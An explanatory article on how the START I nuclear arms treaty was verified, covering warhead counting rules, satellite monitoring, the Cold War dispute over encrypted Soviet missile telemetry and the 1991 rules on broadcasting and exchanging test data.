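# START I data exchanges, missile telemetry sharing and unique identifiers

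## What START I limited and how each side could watch the other

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) required the United States and the Soviet Union to cut their long-range nuclear forces and gave each the means to check the other's cuts. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in Moscow on 31 July 1991. Agreements in the 1970s had capped these weapons, but START I was the first to require both countries to eliminate some, according to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*. No international agency supervised the treaty. Each government declared what it had, and the other checked the declaration against satellite photographs, radio signals it picked up and findings from inspection visits.

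### From the first talks to expiry

President Ronald Reagan opened the talks in May 1982. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I)* (2022), the Soviet side walked out when the United States deployed intermediate-range missiles in Europe, and talks resumed in 1985. The Soviet Union dissolved five months after the treaty was signed, leaving its strategic weapons in Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine.

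The five governments dealt with this in the *Lisbon Protocol* (State Department), a short supplementary agreement of 23 May 1992. The four successor states jointly took over the Soviet obligations. Under the treaty, their combined lands became one "national territory", with the same verification rules throughout. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. In letters to Bush, their leaders guaranteed that the strategic weapons on their soil would be gone within seven years, though Belarus made this conditional on Russia taking them.

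The US Senate gave its consent on 1 October 1992 and the Belarusian parliament followed in February 1993, according to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists (1995). The treaty entered into force on 5 December 1994, when the five parties exchanged their ratification documents in Budapest. They had seven years to make the reductions and finished by the December 2001 deadline. The reduced levels then applied until START I expired on 5 December 2009. A successor, New START, was in force from February 2011 to February 2026.

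### The weapons

The treaty covered three kinds of weapon, which the State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions* defines mainly by range. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based missile that can fly more than 5,500 kilometres. For a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM), the threshold is 600 kilometres. A heavy bomber is one that can fly more than 8,000 kilometres without refuelling, or one of any range that carries long-range nuclear cruise missiles.

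The front of a ballistic missile holds one or more re-entry vehicles, which survive the fall back through the atmosphere and deliver the weapons. A missile with several can send them to different targets. Throw-weight is roughly the useful mass that the boosters can send towards a target: the re-entry vehicles, any decoys, and the device that aims and releases them. Negotiators cared about throw-weight because a missile with spare lifting power could later carry more re-entry vehicles than its owner had declared.

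A deployed missile sits in a launcher ready for use. A non-deployed missile is in storage, transit, repair or testing. To settle arguments about empty launchers, the parties agreed to count every deployed launcher as holding a missile. The main limits applied only to deployed weapons. Among non-deployed missiles, only those for mobile launchers had an overall cap, of 250. A state could keep only a few spare missiles at each silo base but any number in declared storage elsewhere, and there was no overall cap on spare SLBMs.

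### The limits and the starting point

Article II of the State Department's *START Treaty* set ceilings that the parties had to reach in three steps, at 36, 60 and 84 months. *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, a US government commentary reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, gives each side's starting position.

| | United States, September 1990 | Soviet Union, September 1990 | Limit after seven years |
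|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers | 2,246 | 2,500 | 1,600 |
| Attributed warheads | 10,563 | 10,271 | 6,000 |
| of which on ballistic missiles | 8,210 | 9,416 | 4,900 |
| of which on heavy ICBMs | none | 3,080 | 1,540 |
| of which on mobile ICBMs | none | 1,100 or fewer | 1,100 |
| Throw-weight (tonnes) | 2,361.3 | 6,626.3 | 3,600 |

Both sides had to give up a little over 40 per cent of their attributed warheads, but only the Soviet Union had to cut its total throw-weight, by 46 per cent. The limit on heavy ICBMs also affected only the Soviet Union, which had to halve its force of 308, each counted as ten warheads.

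### Attributed warheads

The warheads in the table are "attributed" because START I calculated totals instead of counting physical warheads. The parties gave each type of missile a number, and every deployed missile of that type counted as that many warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding* explains that both sides had agreed the numbers for the types that existed in 1991 and written them into the treaty's database. Each side's total could then be found by multiplication. For example, 154 heavy ICBMs at ten warheads each counted as 1,540 warheads.

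The number could be lower than the most warheads a missile could carry. The Soviet SS-N-23, an SLBM, had apparently flown with as many as ten re-entry vehicles, but negotiators meant to count it as four, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1990), a study that Congress's technical advisers wrote during the treaty negotiations. A submarine with 16 of these missiles would count as 64 warheads but would carry 160 if each missile held ten. The treaty forbade loading a missile above its number, and inspectors could check compliance by looking under the nose cones of a few deployed missiles each year.

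New types needed a rule of their own, since no agreed number existed. The basic figure was the largest number of re-entry vehicles with which the type had flown. If the missile went through the motions of releasing one and let nothing go, that counted too. For most new types there was also a floor, which depended on the missile's throw-weight *T* and the mass *m* of the lightest re-entry vehicle flown on it:

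attributed warheads ≥ 0.4 × *T* ÷ *m*, rounded down to a whole number

A hypothetical missile has a throw-weight of 2,000 kilograms and a re-entry vehicle of 150 kilograms. Forty per cent of the throw-weight is 800 kilograms, and 800 divided by 150 is 5.3, so the missile counts as at least five warheads even if its owner has tested it with only one.

START I counted far fewer warheads on bombers than they could carry. The first 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each, though each could legally carry twenty. The first 180 Soviet ones counted as eight and could carry sixteen. A bomber that carried only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many weapons were on board. The Office of Technology Assessment reprints an estimate that the United States had 5,146 air-launched weapons at the start of 1990. Under the treaty's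 rules, its bombers accounted for 2,353 warheads that September. The dates and methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that the treaty's 6,000-warhead limit did not count every weapon in the arsenal.

In return, the parties got a limit they could check. An analyst who knew a missile's type and the number of launchers could calculate the total without seeing any warheads.

### National technical means and Article IX

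Each side monitored the other mostly through national technical means. These are a state's own instruments for watching another state without entering it: photographic satellites, radars, airborne sensors, and antennas on land and at sea that collect signals from missile tests. By 1990 they were already very good. In an interview that the Office of Technology Assessment quotes, a Soviet general put the resolution of space photographs at 20 to 30 centimetres, enough to make out every player on a football pitch.

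The Congressional Research Service points out in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* that both governments would have run their national technical means with or without a treaty. In Article IX, each side agreed not to interfere with the other's national technical means and not to use concealment that impeded verification. The concealment ban still allowed ordinary cover at ICBM bases and in deployment areas, as well as shelters that protect weapons from the weather.

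Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst, traces the legal protection of monitoring satellites to two 1972 agreements, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the interim agreement on offensive arms. START I included this protection in Article IX, which New START later repeated almost word for word.

### Why silos are easy and mobile missiles are not

A missile silo is a concrete-lined shaft in the ground with a heavy door. It takes months to build and cannot be moved. START I counted a silo once the concrete was in place, or twelve months after digging started if that came sooner. In the 1970s the superpowers limited launchers instead of missiles because, when every ICBM needs a large fixed silo, the number of silos is a fair guide to the number of deployed missiles. Satellites have improved since, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* calls large-scale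 silo construction nearly impossible to conceal.

Submarines and bombers are not much harder to monitor. A missile submarine is enormous, its launch tubes can be counted, and the Soviets kept a large share of their fleet in port. A heavy bomber needs an assembly hall wide enough for its wingspan, a long runway and a guarded base.

Mobile ICBMs ride on trucks or trains so that an enemy cannot find them, which also makes them hard to count. An analyst with one photograph of a launcher at its base on Monday and another of a launcher in a forest on Thursday cannot tell whether there are two launchers or one. Each missile also travels in its own sealed canister, so it needs fewer buildings and less equipment and leaves fewer traces. The Office of Technology Assessment describes a way to exploit the difficulty of counting, called "hot bunking," in which extra launchers take turns in a legitimate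 base so that every photograph of the base shows the permitted number.

START I permitted mobile missiles, which the Soviet Union already had. They made up about 240 of its 1,373 ICBMs, by the same office's figures. The United States never deployed any. A total ban would have been easier to verify, because any sighting would have proved a violation.

So the negotiators required road-mobile launchers to be based in "restricted areas" of at most five square kilometres, each with no more than ten launchers and shelters for only the declared number. The surrounding deployment area, used for exercises and routine movements, could cover up to 125,000 square kilometres, a little less than England. Seven times a year, either side could ask the other to display mobile launchers or bombers in the open at a chosen base. For road-mobile launchers, the host had twelve hours to open the shelter roofs and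 bring the launchers at least halfway out, and had to leave them there until eighteen hours after the request.

This made the declared launchers countable. It did much less to reveal a missile that never came near a declared base, and the Congressional Research Service concedes that the rules for mobile missiles as a whole would not have stopped a determined Soviet effort to build and hide some. Analysts disagreed about how much that mattered. *Verifying START*, from the Arms Control Association, argued that, given the forces both sides kept, only large-scale cheating would matter militarily, and that it would be easy to detect. The Office of Technology Assessment was more careful and left open what would count as significant. It observed that a state wanting a secret reserve could more cheaply stockpile extra silo missiles, which the office expected the treaty to leave unlimited.

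### The design

The verification system combined five measures with national technical means. Each side declared the numbers, types, locations and technical data of its treaty-limited items, meaning the missiles, launchers, bombers and related objects whose number or location the treaty restricted. It notified the other side when those data changed or when certain items moved. It broadcast its telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios down during a test flight, in a form the other side could record and read, with a small yearly quota of exceptions. It put a unique identifier, in practice a serial number, on every mobile ICBM. It also admitted the other side's officers for twelve types of inspection and exhibition and, separately, to keep a permanent watch at the gates of plants that assembled mobile missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *START* (1991) describes these measures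 as interlocking supplements to national technical means. A side that made a false declaration had to keep it consistent with satellite photographs, earlier declarations and anything inspectors might later find, so each added measure made cheating harder.

START I therefore had on-site inspection but no central inspectorate. Every inspector came from a list drawn up by one of the parties. American officers inspected sites in the Soviet successor states and reported to Washington, while inspectors from the other side visited sites in the United States and reported to their own governments. The parties could take disputes to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, which met when either side asked. The commission was made up of the parties themselves and had no neutral judge, so it could settle a question only if they agreed.

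Under the State Department's *Protocol on ICBM and SLBM Throw-weight*, the state that built a new missile calculated and declared its throw-weight. If the other side disputed the figure, the declared value stood until the commission resolved the matter. Verification relied on national technical means, so a side that doubted the figure had to base its case on the missile's test flights.

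## Missile test telemetry and the encryption dispute before 1990

Anyone with a suitable antenna in line of sight of a missile can record its telemetry, so the recording could be used as evidence to challenge a declared throw-weight. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had argued for more than a decade over how much of the signal the country testing the missile could hide.

### What a missile transmits

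When the launch-pad cable falls away, engineers lose their last physical connection to a missile and must rely on radio, as Brandwein explained in *Telemetry Analysis*, a secret 1960s article that the CIA released in 1994. Sensors throughout the missile take measurements such as pressure, temperature, acceleration, propellant level and turbine speed. Each reading becomes an electrical signal, which a transmitter sends to stations along the flight path.

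*The Foreign Missile and Space Telemetry Collection Story* (Bernard, 2004), a history written for the US National Security Agency, describes two ways a missile's owner uses telemetry. During the flight, the data help range staff decide whether to destroy a missile that has gone off course. Afterwards, designers use the data to work out how the engines and guidance performed.

Missile tests produce a lot of data. According to *Verification* (Krass 1985), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, test equipment for the American Trident I SLBM sampled 192 channels 400 times a second. This produced 76,800 numbers a second, each between 0 and 255.

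The transmitted numbers mean little without the range of each sensor and a key that shows which channel carries which measurement. The missile's owner has both. In an example from Krass, a sensor that covers the range from 50 to 60 degrees sends the number 50. The owner uses the range to calculate a reading of 50 + 10 × 50/256, or 51.95 degrees, which an eavesdropper who does not know the range cannot do. According to Brandwein, American analysts had two serious handicaps: they lacked the key and the conversion factors, and their intercepts usually covered only the part of the flight above the listener's horizon.

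### Listening from outside

The Earth's curvature hides a low-flying missile from a distant receiver, so geography gave the Soviet Union an advantage in monitoring tests. The United States launched its test missiles from its coasts, where Soviet trawlers with sophisticated receivers could come quite close, while Soviet test sites lay deep inland. Krass lists American ground stations in Norway, Turkey and China, as well as aircraft that patrolled the Soviet border, but these often missed the start of a flight, which was important for calculating a missile's launch-weight. The United States lost two more stations, in Iran, because of the 1979 revolution, and several senators argued that without them it could not adequately verify the arms treaty then before the Senate.

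Once a missile had climbed above about 100 kilometres, more distant stations, aircraft and satellites could also pick up its signal. According to press reports, the American Rhyolite satellite had a dish 21.3 metres across for this, though Krass found the published accounts of such satellites confusing and sometimes contradictory.

American access to telemetry was better towards the end of a missile's flight. Soviet ICBMs came down on the Kamchatka peninsula or, in full-range tests, in the Pacific. *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War* (Bernard 2016) describes a receiving station on Shemya Island, Alaska, with equipment dating from 1967, which mainly targeted missiles falling towards Kamchatka. Specially equipped Navy aircraft flew from the same island, and two converted range ships sailed several times a year when the Americans expected a test. The Pentagon set up a warning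 centre in 1964 to alert these crews in time.

The recordings were often poor. An American analyst whom Bernard quotes in the earlier history called the raw data "noisy, degraded, incomplete, and imperfectly instrumented".

### Identifying the channels

Analysts began with the measurements that any rocket designer needs. Telemetry from every test flight includes acceleration and combustion chamber pressure. For a liquid-fuelled missile, it probably also includes readings for the pumps, the turbine and the flow of fuel and oxidiser. Brandwein and his colleagues knew what these looked like on American flights, so they searched the Soviet recordings for similar readings and used physics to test each guess.

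Acceleration was the most useful. An engine with constant thrust pushes a missile that gets lighter every second as it burns propellant, so the acceleration rises along a predictable curve:

*a* × (*K*₁ − *t*) = *K*₂

Here *a* is acceleration and *t* is time. *K*₁ is the starting mass divided by the rate at which the engine burns propellant, and *K*₂ is the thrust divided by the same rate. A trace that follows this curve is probably the accelerometer. Thrust is proportional to chamber pressure, so a second trace with the same small wobbles but without the rising curve is a good candidate for the pressure reading. Engine shutdown helps to identify more channels, because pump pressure drops to zero in well under a second while the heavy turbine takes four to eight seconds to coast to a stop.

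Some channels revealed the missile's dimensions. Liquid in a fairly full tank sloshes at a rate that depends only on the tank's diameter and the missile's acceleration, so an analyst could calculate the diameter from a slow ripple in the fuel-level trace. The level sensors also helped analysts identify the propellant. If one tank emptied twice as fast as the other, the oxidiser was more likely to be nitric acid than liquid oxygen.

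### From acceleration to throw-weight

Newton's second law, acceleration = thrust / mass, links accelerometer readings to throw-weight. Suppose a hypothetical missile's engine produces a steady thrust of 100 kilonewtons and there is no air resistance. When the accelerometer reads 20 m/s², the mass is 100,000 ÷ 20, or 5,000 kilograms. By the time it reads 25 m/s², the mass has fallen to 4,000 kilograms because the engine has burned 1,000 kilograms of propellant.

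Suppose the engine shuts down when the reading reaches 50 m/s². The missile then has a mass of 2,000 kilograms, made up of the empty rocket stage and everything it carries. If analysts estimate the empty stage at 800 kilograms, the remaining 1,200 kilograms is roughly the throw-weight.

The calculation depends on knowing the thrust, which the missile does not transmit. Without it, the two readings still show that the missile has lost a fifth of its mass, but not how many kilograms that is. Most of what Brandwein could get directly from a trace was a ratio of this kind. His article includes the acceleration record of a two-stage missile whose second stage ignited at 105 seconds and shut down at 250. If the engine had kept burning mass at the same rate, the curve would have reached infinity at 308 seconds, when no mass was left. The propellant used is therefore proportional to the 145 seconds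 of burning, and the mass that remained is proportional to the 58 seconds after shutdown. The payload and empty stage together weighed 58/145, or 0.4 times, as much as the propellant, which sets an upper limit on the payload.

To turn ratios into kilograms, analysts needed at least one real weight or size from another source. They also needed the accelerometer's scale. Occasionally the atmosphere carried a signal over the horizon from a missile still on its pad. Because a stationary accelerometer reads exactly one *g*, analysts could use that reading to calibrate the measurements from the rest of the flight. More often they had to reconstruct the scale from the trajectory.

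Analysts used each result as an input to the next calculation, and Brandwein warned that a mistake would carry through in the same way. Brandwein's *The SS-8 Controversy* describes how presuppositions hampered the analysis of a Soviet ICBM that first flew in 1961. Repetition helped, because test ranges tend to keep the same formats to save money on equipment and computing, and after many flights a listener can recognise the patterns. Krass thought it reasonable to infer that by the 1980s each superpower could read a significant part of the other's unencrypted telemetry.

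### The SALT II clause

Encryption could stop this cheaply. The sender adds a secret string of digits, the key, to the data, and only someone with the same key can subtract it. Missile tests are infrequent enough for the sender to use a new key each time, which makes the message practically unbreakable. Most countries apparently encrypt their missile telemetry today, according to the National Security Archive (2020).

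The Soviet Union began encrypting its missile test telemetry in the mid-1970s. According to Krass, it had learned through espionage how much American satellites could pick up. The two countries were then negotiating SALT II, the second agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979.

SALT II limited new types of missile as well as the number of launchers. Each side could test and deploy only one new type of light ICBM. A missile counted as new if it differed from an existing type by more than 5 per cent in length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight, or if it had a different number of stages or kind of propellant. If an existing type carried a single re-entry vehicle on a separate final stage, the re-entry vehicle had to make up at least half the throw-weight, so that the owner could not quickly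 convert the missile to carry several. If the invented missile above had been of this sort, its re-entry vehicle would have had to weigh at least 600 kilograms. A satellite photograph does not show what a missile weighs, so these rules made telemetry much more important.

An agreed statement attached to the treaty let each side choose how to transmit test data, including by encryption. It prohibited only "deliberate denial" of telemetry, and only "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". The wording also covered other ways to withhold data, such as recording the measurements on a tape inside the missile and recovering it after the flight, or using a weak, narrow beam that only the testing state's own stations could receive.

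Within the US government, the CIA, which had spent vast sums on listening satellites, most strongly supported a total ban on encryption. Other officials thought the American armed forces might sometimes want to encrypt their own tests. Krass reports that the United States never formally proposed a ban, ostensibly because its delegation was sure the Soviets would refuse. General Edward Rowny, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks and came to oppose the treaty, remembered a firmer American position. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, he describes it as "No encryption, period" and says the United States gave way in December 1978.

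The Soviet Union had some reason to object to a ban on encryption, because the measurements that reveal a missile's throw-weight also help an adversary estimate its accuracy, which SALT II did not limit. Soviet negotiators held that verification should collect only the information needed to check specific obligations.

Critics thought the compromise was circular. Rowny called it a "Catch 22" because the Soviets promised not to encrypt information that the treaty's provisions covered, then kept those provisions from covering the items the Americans wanted.

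Complaints ran into a similar problem, because a government could show that encryption impeded verification only by saying which measurement it needed and could not get. When the Americans raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, the private forum for disputes about the treaty, the Soviet delegates reportedly asked them to describe in detail what data they needed and what was missing. The Americans were reluctant to answer, because a full reply would have revealed how they collected and analysed telemetry, how heavily they depended on it and where their coverage was weak. It would also have shown Soviet engineers which channels were most worth hiding. Krass foresaw trouble even between governments acting in good faith, since one side might drop a channel its designers no longer needed and then face a protest that the other side needed it for verification.

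### The SS-25

The dispute became most intense over a road-mobile Soviet ICBM with a single re-entry vehicle. American officials called it the SS-X-25 during testing and the SS-25 once it was in service. The Soviet Union had already declared another missile, the SS-X-24, as the one new type permitted under SALT II. The Senate had never approved that treaty, and in 1981 the United States announced that it would not ratify it, but each government said it would respect the terms if the other did. American charges about Soviet conduct after 1981 therefore concerned a broken political commitment.

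President Reagan sent Congress the first official list of alleged Soviet arms control violations in January 1984. Senator James McClure had the unclassified text printed in the Congressional Record in *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements* (1984), along with a much longer list of his own. A year later, the White House updated the findings in *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), then a secret directive.

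| Charge | January 1984 | February 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption impeded verification | Violation | Violation reaffirmed |
| The SS-X-25 was a second new type | Probable violation; evidence "somewhat ambiguous" | Violation, on "convincing evidence" from two years of tests |
| Its re-entry vehicle was less than half the throw-weight | Violation if the missile counted as an existing type, based on one test | Reaffirmed |

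The official findings objected to the "nature and extent" of the encryption but did not state how much of the signal was encrypted. The percentages that circulated came from people campaigning for a harder line. McClure's own list gave 95 to 100 per cent encryption for the SS-X-25 and several other missiles. The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* (1984), an advocacy paper from a conservative think tank, gave more than 90 per cent for the SS-X-25 and also accused the Soviets of jamming American satellites. Krass had seen press reports of complete encryption on several tests, but described the reports of jamming as unconfirmed.

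The Soviet government denied that the SS-X-25 was a new type of missile. As a version of an existing missile, it would have been permitted. Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov had declared in 1979 that Soviet tests would not encrypt information essential to verifying the treaty, and that the two sides had agreed on this. In line with that position, the Soviet government asked the Americans to identify the missing data. Reagan told Congress in a public message in February 1985 that the Soviet explanations were not satisfactory (White House, 1985).

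Neither side's case was complete. If the press reports of total encryption were right, Ustinov's assurance could hardly be true, because the other side cannot read any telemetry from a fully encrypted test. But the Americans grew more confident in their charge about the new type during two years of encrypted tests, so they must have had other evidence. Infra-red satellites and radars tracked the same flights, and Krass thought that such sources could give useful information about a missile, though possibly less complete or precise than telemetry. The charge about the re-entry vehicle's weight had less support in 1984, when data were available from only one test.

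Krass doubted that the encryption was meant to conceal a forbidden missile, because hiding one violation behind a more obvious one would have been clumsy. He suggested that the Soviet Union might have been responding to what it saw as American violations, or trying to give the United States a reason to ratify SALT II and settle the limits on encryption in the commission. Disagreements within the Soviet leadership might also have contributed.

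Diplomacy did not change Soviet conduct. The Soviet Union deployed the missile in 1985, and the Pentagon's *Soviet military power* called the deployment a violation. According to the White House's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, a December 1985 report found that the Soviets had corrected none of their violations, and Reagan concluded in May 1986 that they had made no real progress.

### Replacing the test

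In 1985 Krass identified three ways to resolve the encryption dispute. The parties could ban all encryption, or they could drop every limit that needed telemetry to verify it and so give up many restrictions on missile improvements. They could also ratify SALT II and let the Standing Consultative Commission define which data each side had to leave readable. This would have required continual negotiation over the details that both intelligence services wanted to protect. Krass preferred a complete ban as the simplest option and the best combination of significance and achievability.

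The Reagan administration drew a similar lesson, calling in a February 1985 directive for "unambiguous provisions" in future agreements. The directive also made the compliance report available to the American team preparing for new arms talks in Geneva. Six years later, START I prohibited encryption and other ways of denying telemetry, except in cases the treaty listed. Outside those exceptions, a government could object to the encryption itself without revealing what data it had hoped to read.

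## The 1991 rules on telemetry: open broadcast and exchange of tapes

A ban on encryption solves only part of the problem, because a listener must also be able to receive the signal. In 1990 the START I negotiators therefore had to decide how missiles should transmit data as well as what they should transmit. American officials called the whole subject "data denial" and argued about it among themselves until December.

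### One watt or current practices

One proposal would have set a minimum transmitting power of one watt. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, thought this was a poor guarantee. Its director, Martin Faga, wrote to the director of central intelligence on 18 October 1990, in a letter filed with the NRO's *DNRO-DCI Memo Re* (1990), that he wanted each side to keep transmitting according to its "current practices". That would keep the power at a level that already let the Americans collect the signal, and it would also cover features of the signal other than power. Faga also wanted the two sides to exchange telemetry data, in case the conditions for collecting it later changed.

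Faga's staff also hoped to avoid "future cost growth", presumably because weaker Soviet signals would have required more sensitive satellites. The Senate intelligence committee already had doubts about monitoring the treaty, and Faga warned that the one-watt rule could become a major issue during ratification.

Richard Burt, the chief American negotiator in Geneva, also worried about ratification but was more impatient with the specialists. In *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation*, he told Secretary of State James Baker in November that data denial was perhaps the most crucial of the hardest open issues. The two sides still disagreed about power levels and the number of exceptions. Burt had thought a deal was taking shape, but now suspected that "technical types" in the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies might make one impossible.

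The specialists had some reason to be stubborn, because the data officials could collect under existing Soviet practices left little room for concessions. The National Reconnaissance Office's *Telemetry Parameter Definitions for START*, a memo of 29 November 1990, described that data as "adequate but not robust". It proposed that the treaty require practices "sufficient" for the other side to monitor it, and define sufficiency by the power and modulation then in use.

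Without that definition, "sufficient" would have been as hard to enforce as the SALT II clause. Even with it, a government that wanted to prove a signal had weakened might have had to reveal how well its receivers worked.

The White House settled the American position after a meeting on 6 December. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Brent Scowcroft circulated a paper that asked for current practices on existing missiles and a tape of every flight. As a fallback, if the Soviets refused the rule on current practices but agreed to exchange tapes, each side could adopt the other's way of transmitting. The reconnaissance office had described tapes as an enhancement to interception, but the White House now valued them enough to give up some control over the signal.

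A few days later, the Americans gave the Soviets a version of this plan, which is reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1990). Each side would have kept the power, frequency, bandwidth and modulation it used on 1 December 1990 for five years, while the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission negotiated permanent standards. The Americans let the Soviets know that they would accept three years. General Rowny's recollections for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers list the Soviet refusal to exchange telemetry among the major issues that remained before the July 1991 summit.

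The signed treaty included an exchange of tapes, so Faga got the safeguard, but apparently not the rule it was supposed to back up. The US government's commentary on Article X, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, mentions neither a minimum power nor a duty to keep to current practices.

### The duty to broadcast

Article X required a state to take measurements on board during every flight test of an ICBM or SLBM and to broadcast all the information it obtained from them, apart from some listed exceptions. The state conducting the test decided what to measure.

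The 1991 rules settled in advance the dispute Krass had foreseen over dropped channels by allowing a state to stop taking any measurement it no longer needed. But the state could not withhold the results of measurements it did take, or fly a missile without broadcasting telemetry and then claim it had no tape to hand over.

Article X also banned any practice intended to deny full access to the data, including encryption, jamming, narrow directional beaming and encapsulation. Jamming means creating interference on the frequencies the missile uses. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* (1991), the two delegations agreed at their final meeting that the ban on beaming was meant to ensure "near-omnidirectional radiation", a signal that goes out in almost every direction.

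Encapsulation means recording data on board for recovery after the flight. *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, a press report from the last stage of the SALT II talks, described a Soviet device that American officials called a "tape bucket". After a stage separated, the missile dropped a capsule that carried the data for that part of the flight down by parachute.

Re-entry vehicles have their own transmitters, and the treaty let states hide some of what those transmitters sent. Without a further rule, a state could have sent its booster data through a re-entry vehicle and encrypted it there. Article X therefore prohibited re-entry vehicles from broadcasting data about the boosters or the self-contained dispensing mechanism, which aims and releases the re-entry vehicles.

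These duties began only when the treaty entered into force. As an interim measure, both governments declared that they would stop encrypting and jamming telemetry 120 days after signature, for one year or until entry into force, whichever came sooner. Under those terms, the pledges expired in November 1992, two years before the treaty took effect.

### Tapes and playback machines

The testing state also had to hand over tapes of the telemetry it had broadcast. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Telemetric Information*, a copy of the treaty's Telemetry Protocol with later amendments, contains the detailed rules. The protocol originally gave the state 50 days after a flight to deliver the tapes, but the parties later extended this deadline.

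The tapes had to contain all the information broadcast, but the state did not have to hand over every recording. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, a commentary by US officials, explains that if several ground stations had recorded the same signal, the state could merge their recordings and leave out the duplication. It could also supply copies instead of originals.

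Each tape came with a summary that gave the type of missile, the date, the recorder, the tape speed, the contents and frequency of each track, and how the equipment had encoded the data. The summary also had to list any periods when the recording was missing or poor, with an explanation where possible.

Each state chose its own recording method, so the other side might receive a tape it had no machine to play. The protocol therefore required each side to demonstrate its tapes and playback equipment within 120 days of signature, and again at least 30 days before any test that used different equipment. The other side could then ask to acquire the machines.

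A later annex to the protocol lists the equipment that the United States and Russia agreed to give each other. The Russian equipment included magnetic recorders and a unit for demodulating the signal. The American equipment included a professional tape recorder, a Panasonic video cassette recorder and a colour monitor. Each country paid for the equipment it gave and for installing it, and had to supply the manuals, though only in its own language.

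### What the key revealed

A telemetry recording is a string of bits. Equipment on the missile groups the bits into words and the words into frames, and marks the start or end of each frame with a distinctive pattern. The protocol required the testing state to give the number of bits in a word, words in a frame and frames per second, and the location of the pattern and of every data element. The state also had to explain any compression, error correction or other encoding. These requirements applied to everything the missile broadcast except the transmissions from its re-entry vehicles.

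For most measurements, the description went no further. Each element needed a designator, such as a number, but not a name. The state had to supply names and conversion factors only for the data needed to determine:

- the acceleration of the stages and the dispensing mechanism;
- the times when they separated;
- the times when the missile commanded re-entry vehicles to separate and released them.

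Suppose a missile sends 50 frames a second, each containing 100 eight-bit words, for a total of 40,000 bits a second. The testing state might report that word 17 holds the forward acceleration, at 0.4 m/s² per unit, so a value of 150 means 60 m/s². If word 18 holds the pressure in the combustion chamber, the state must disclose where the number is and how to read its bits, but it can label the number "element 18" and give no scale. The other side has a clean series of numbers but must work out what they measure, much as Brandwein's colleagues had done.

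In the paper it gave the Soviets in December 1990, the United States asked for enough information to convert all the telemetry on the tapes, except re-entry vehicle data, into numerical values and engineering units. The final text required this full information only for a short list of measurements. At the last meeting in Geneva, both delegations agreed that the data on this list were necessary for verification and that the duty to name and scale measurements did not extend to others.

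The 1991 telemetry rules avoided a problem that had blocked progress in the Standing Consultative Commission, where the Americans had not wanted to say which data they needed. START I specified the data in advance, in a way that revealed little about how American analysts worked.

### The acceleration profile

The testing state also had to supply a calculated profile of the missile's acceleration throughout the flight, covering all stages and the dispensing mechanism. The profile had to give at least five values a second in three dimensions, with a precision better than 0.1 m/s², relative to an inertial frame (a set of axes that does not accelerate or rotate). The American paper of December 1990 had specified almost identical requirements.

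The acceleration data were more than precise enough for estimating mass. The hypothetical missile in the previous section had a thrust of 100 kilonewtons and an acceleration of 50 m/s² at engine shutdown, so its mass was 2,000 kilograms. If the acceleration had been 50.1 m/s², the mass would have been 1,996 kilograms, a difference of 4 kilograms. An error of 1 per cent in the thrust would have changed the result by 20 kilograms. The protocol did not require the testing state to disclose the thrust, so analysts still had to estimate it, and it was the least certain value in the calculation.

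The profile also helped analysts count re-entry vehicles. Suppose a dispensing mechanism and its load have a mass of 1,200 kilograms, and a small engine pushes them with a force of 1,200 newtons. They accelerate at 1 m/s². After the mechanism releases a 150-kilogram re-entry vehicle, the same force produces an acceleration of 1.14 m/s², an increase large enough to show at the required precision. If the mechanism performs the same manoeuvre without releasing anything, this increase does not appear. START I counted that manoeuvre as a re-entry vehicle too, which is one reason the state had to reveal the times of the separation commands as well as the releases.

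Because a state could choose what to measure, it did not have to measure acceleration. The acceleration profile it supplied had to draw on all relevant measurements, both from the missile and from outside sources such as tracking radars. If these were not precise enough, the state had to supply the best profile it could. If it had made no relevant measurements, it still had to provide a profile based on its engineers' estimates. American officials thought this unlikely. The other side would then have had little more than those estimates to rely on, unless its own radars had tracked the flight.

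The State Department's *Provision of Tapes and Data Associated with the Analysis of Telemetric Information* sets out the parties' later agreement on where the profile could stop. The profile had to continue for at least ten seconds after the last procedure for releasing a re-entry vehicle. It could end earlier if the missile no longer responded to control signals, but the testing state had to give that as the reason.

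### The exceptions

Each side could encapsulate or encrypt some data in up to eleven flight tests a year. A test in which it did both counted as two. No more than four of the eleven could involve any one type of missile that had ever flown with a dispensing mechanism. These exceptions all concerned the front section, which carries the re-entry vehicles. Neither side could encrypt data about the boosters or the dispensing mechanism.

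| | Encapsulation | Encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted data | Measurements from re-entry vehicles | Measurements from the front section or its elements, including re-entry vehicles |
| Part of the flight | The plasma phase only, except on the Minuteman II | After the front section or element had separated from the dispensing mechanism, or from the final stage if there was no such mechanism |
| Missiles | Any type, within the yearly quotas | Former and retired types, plus one existing type in at most two tests a year |

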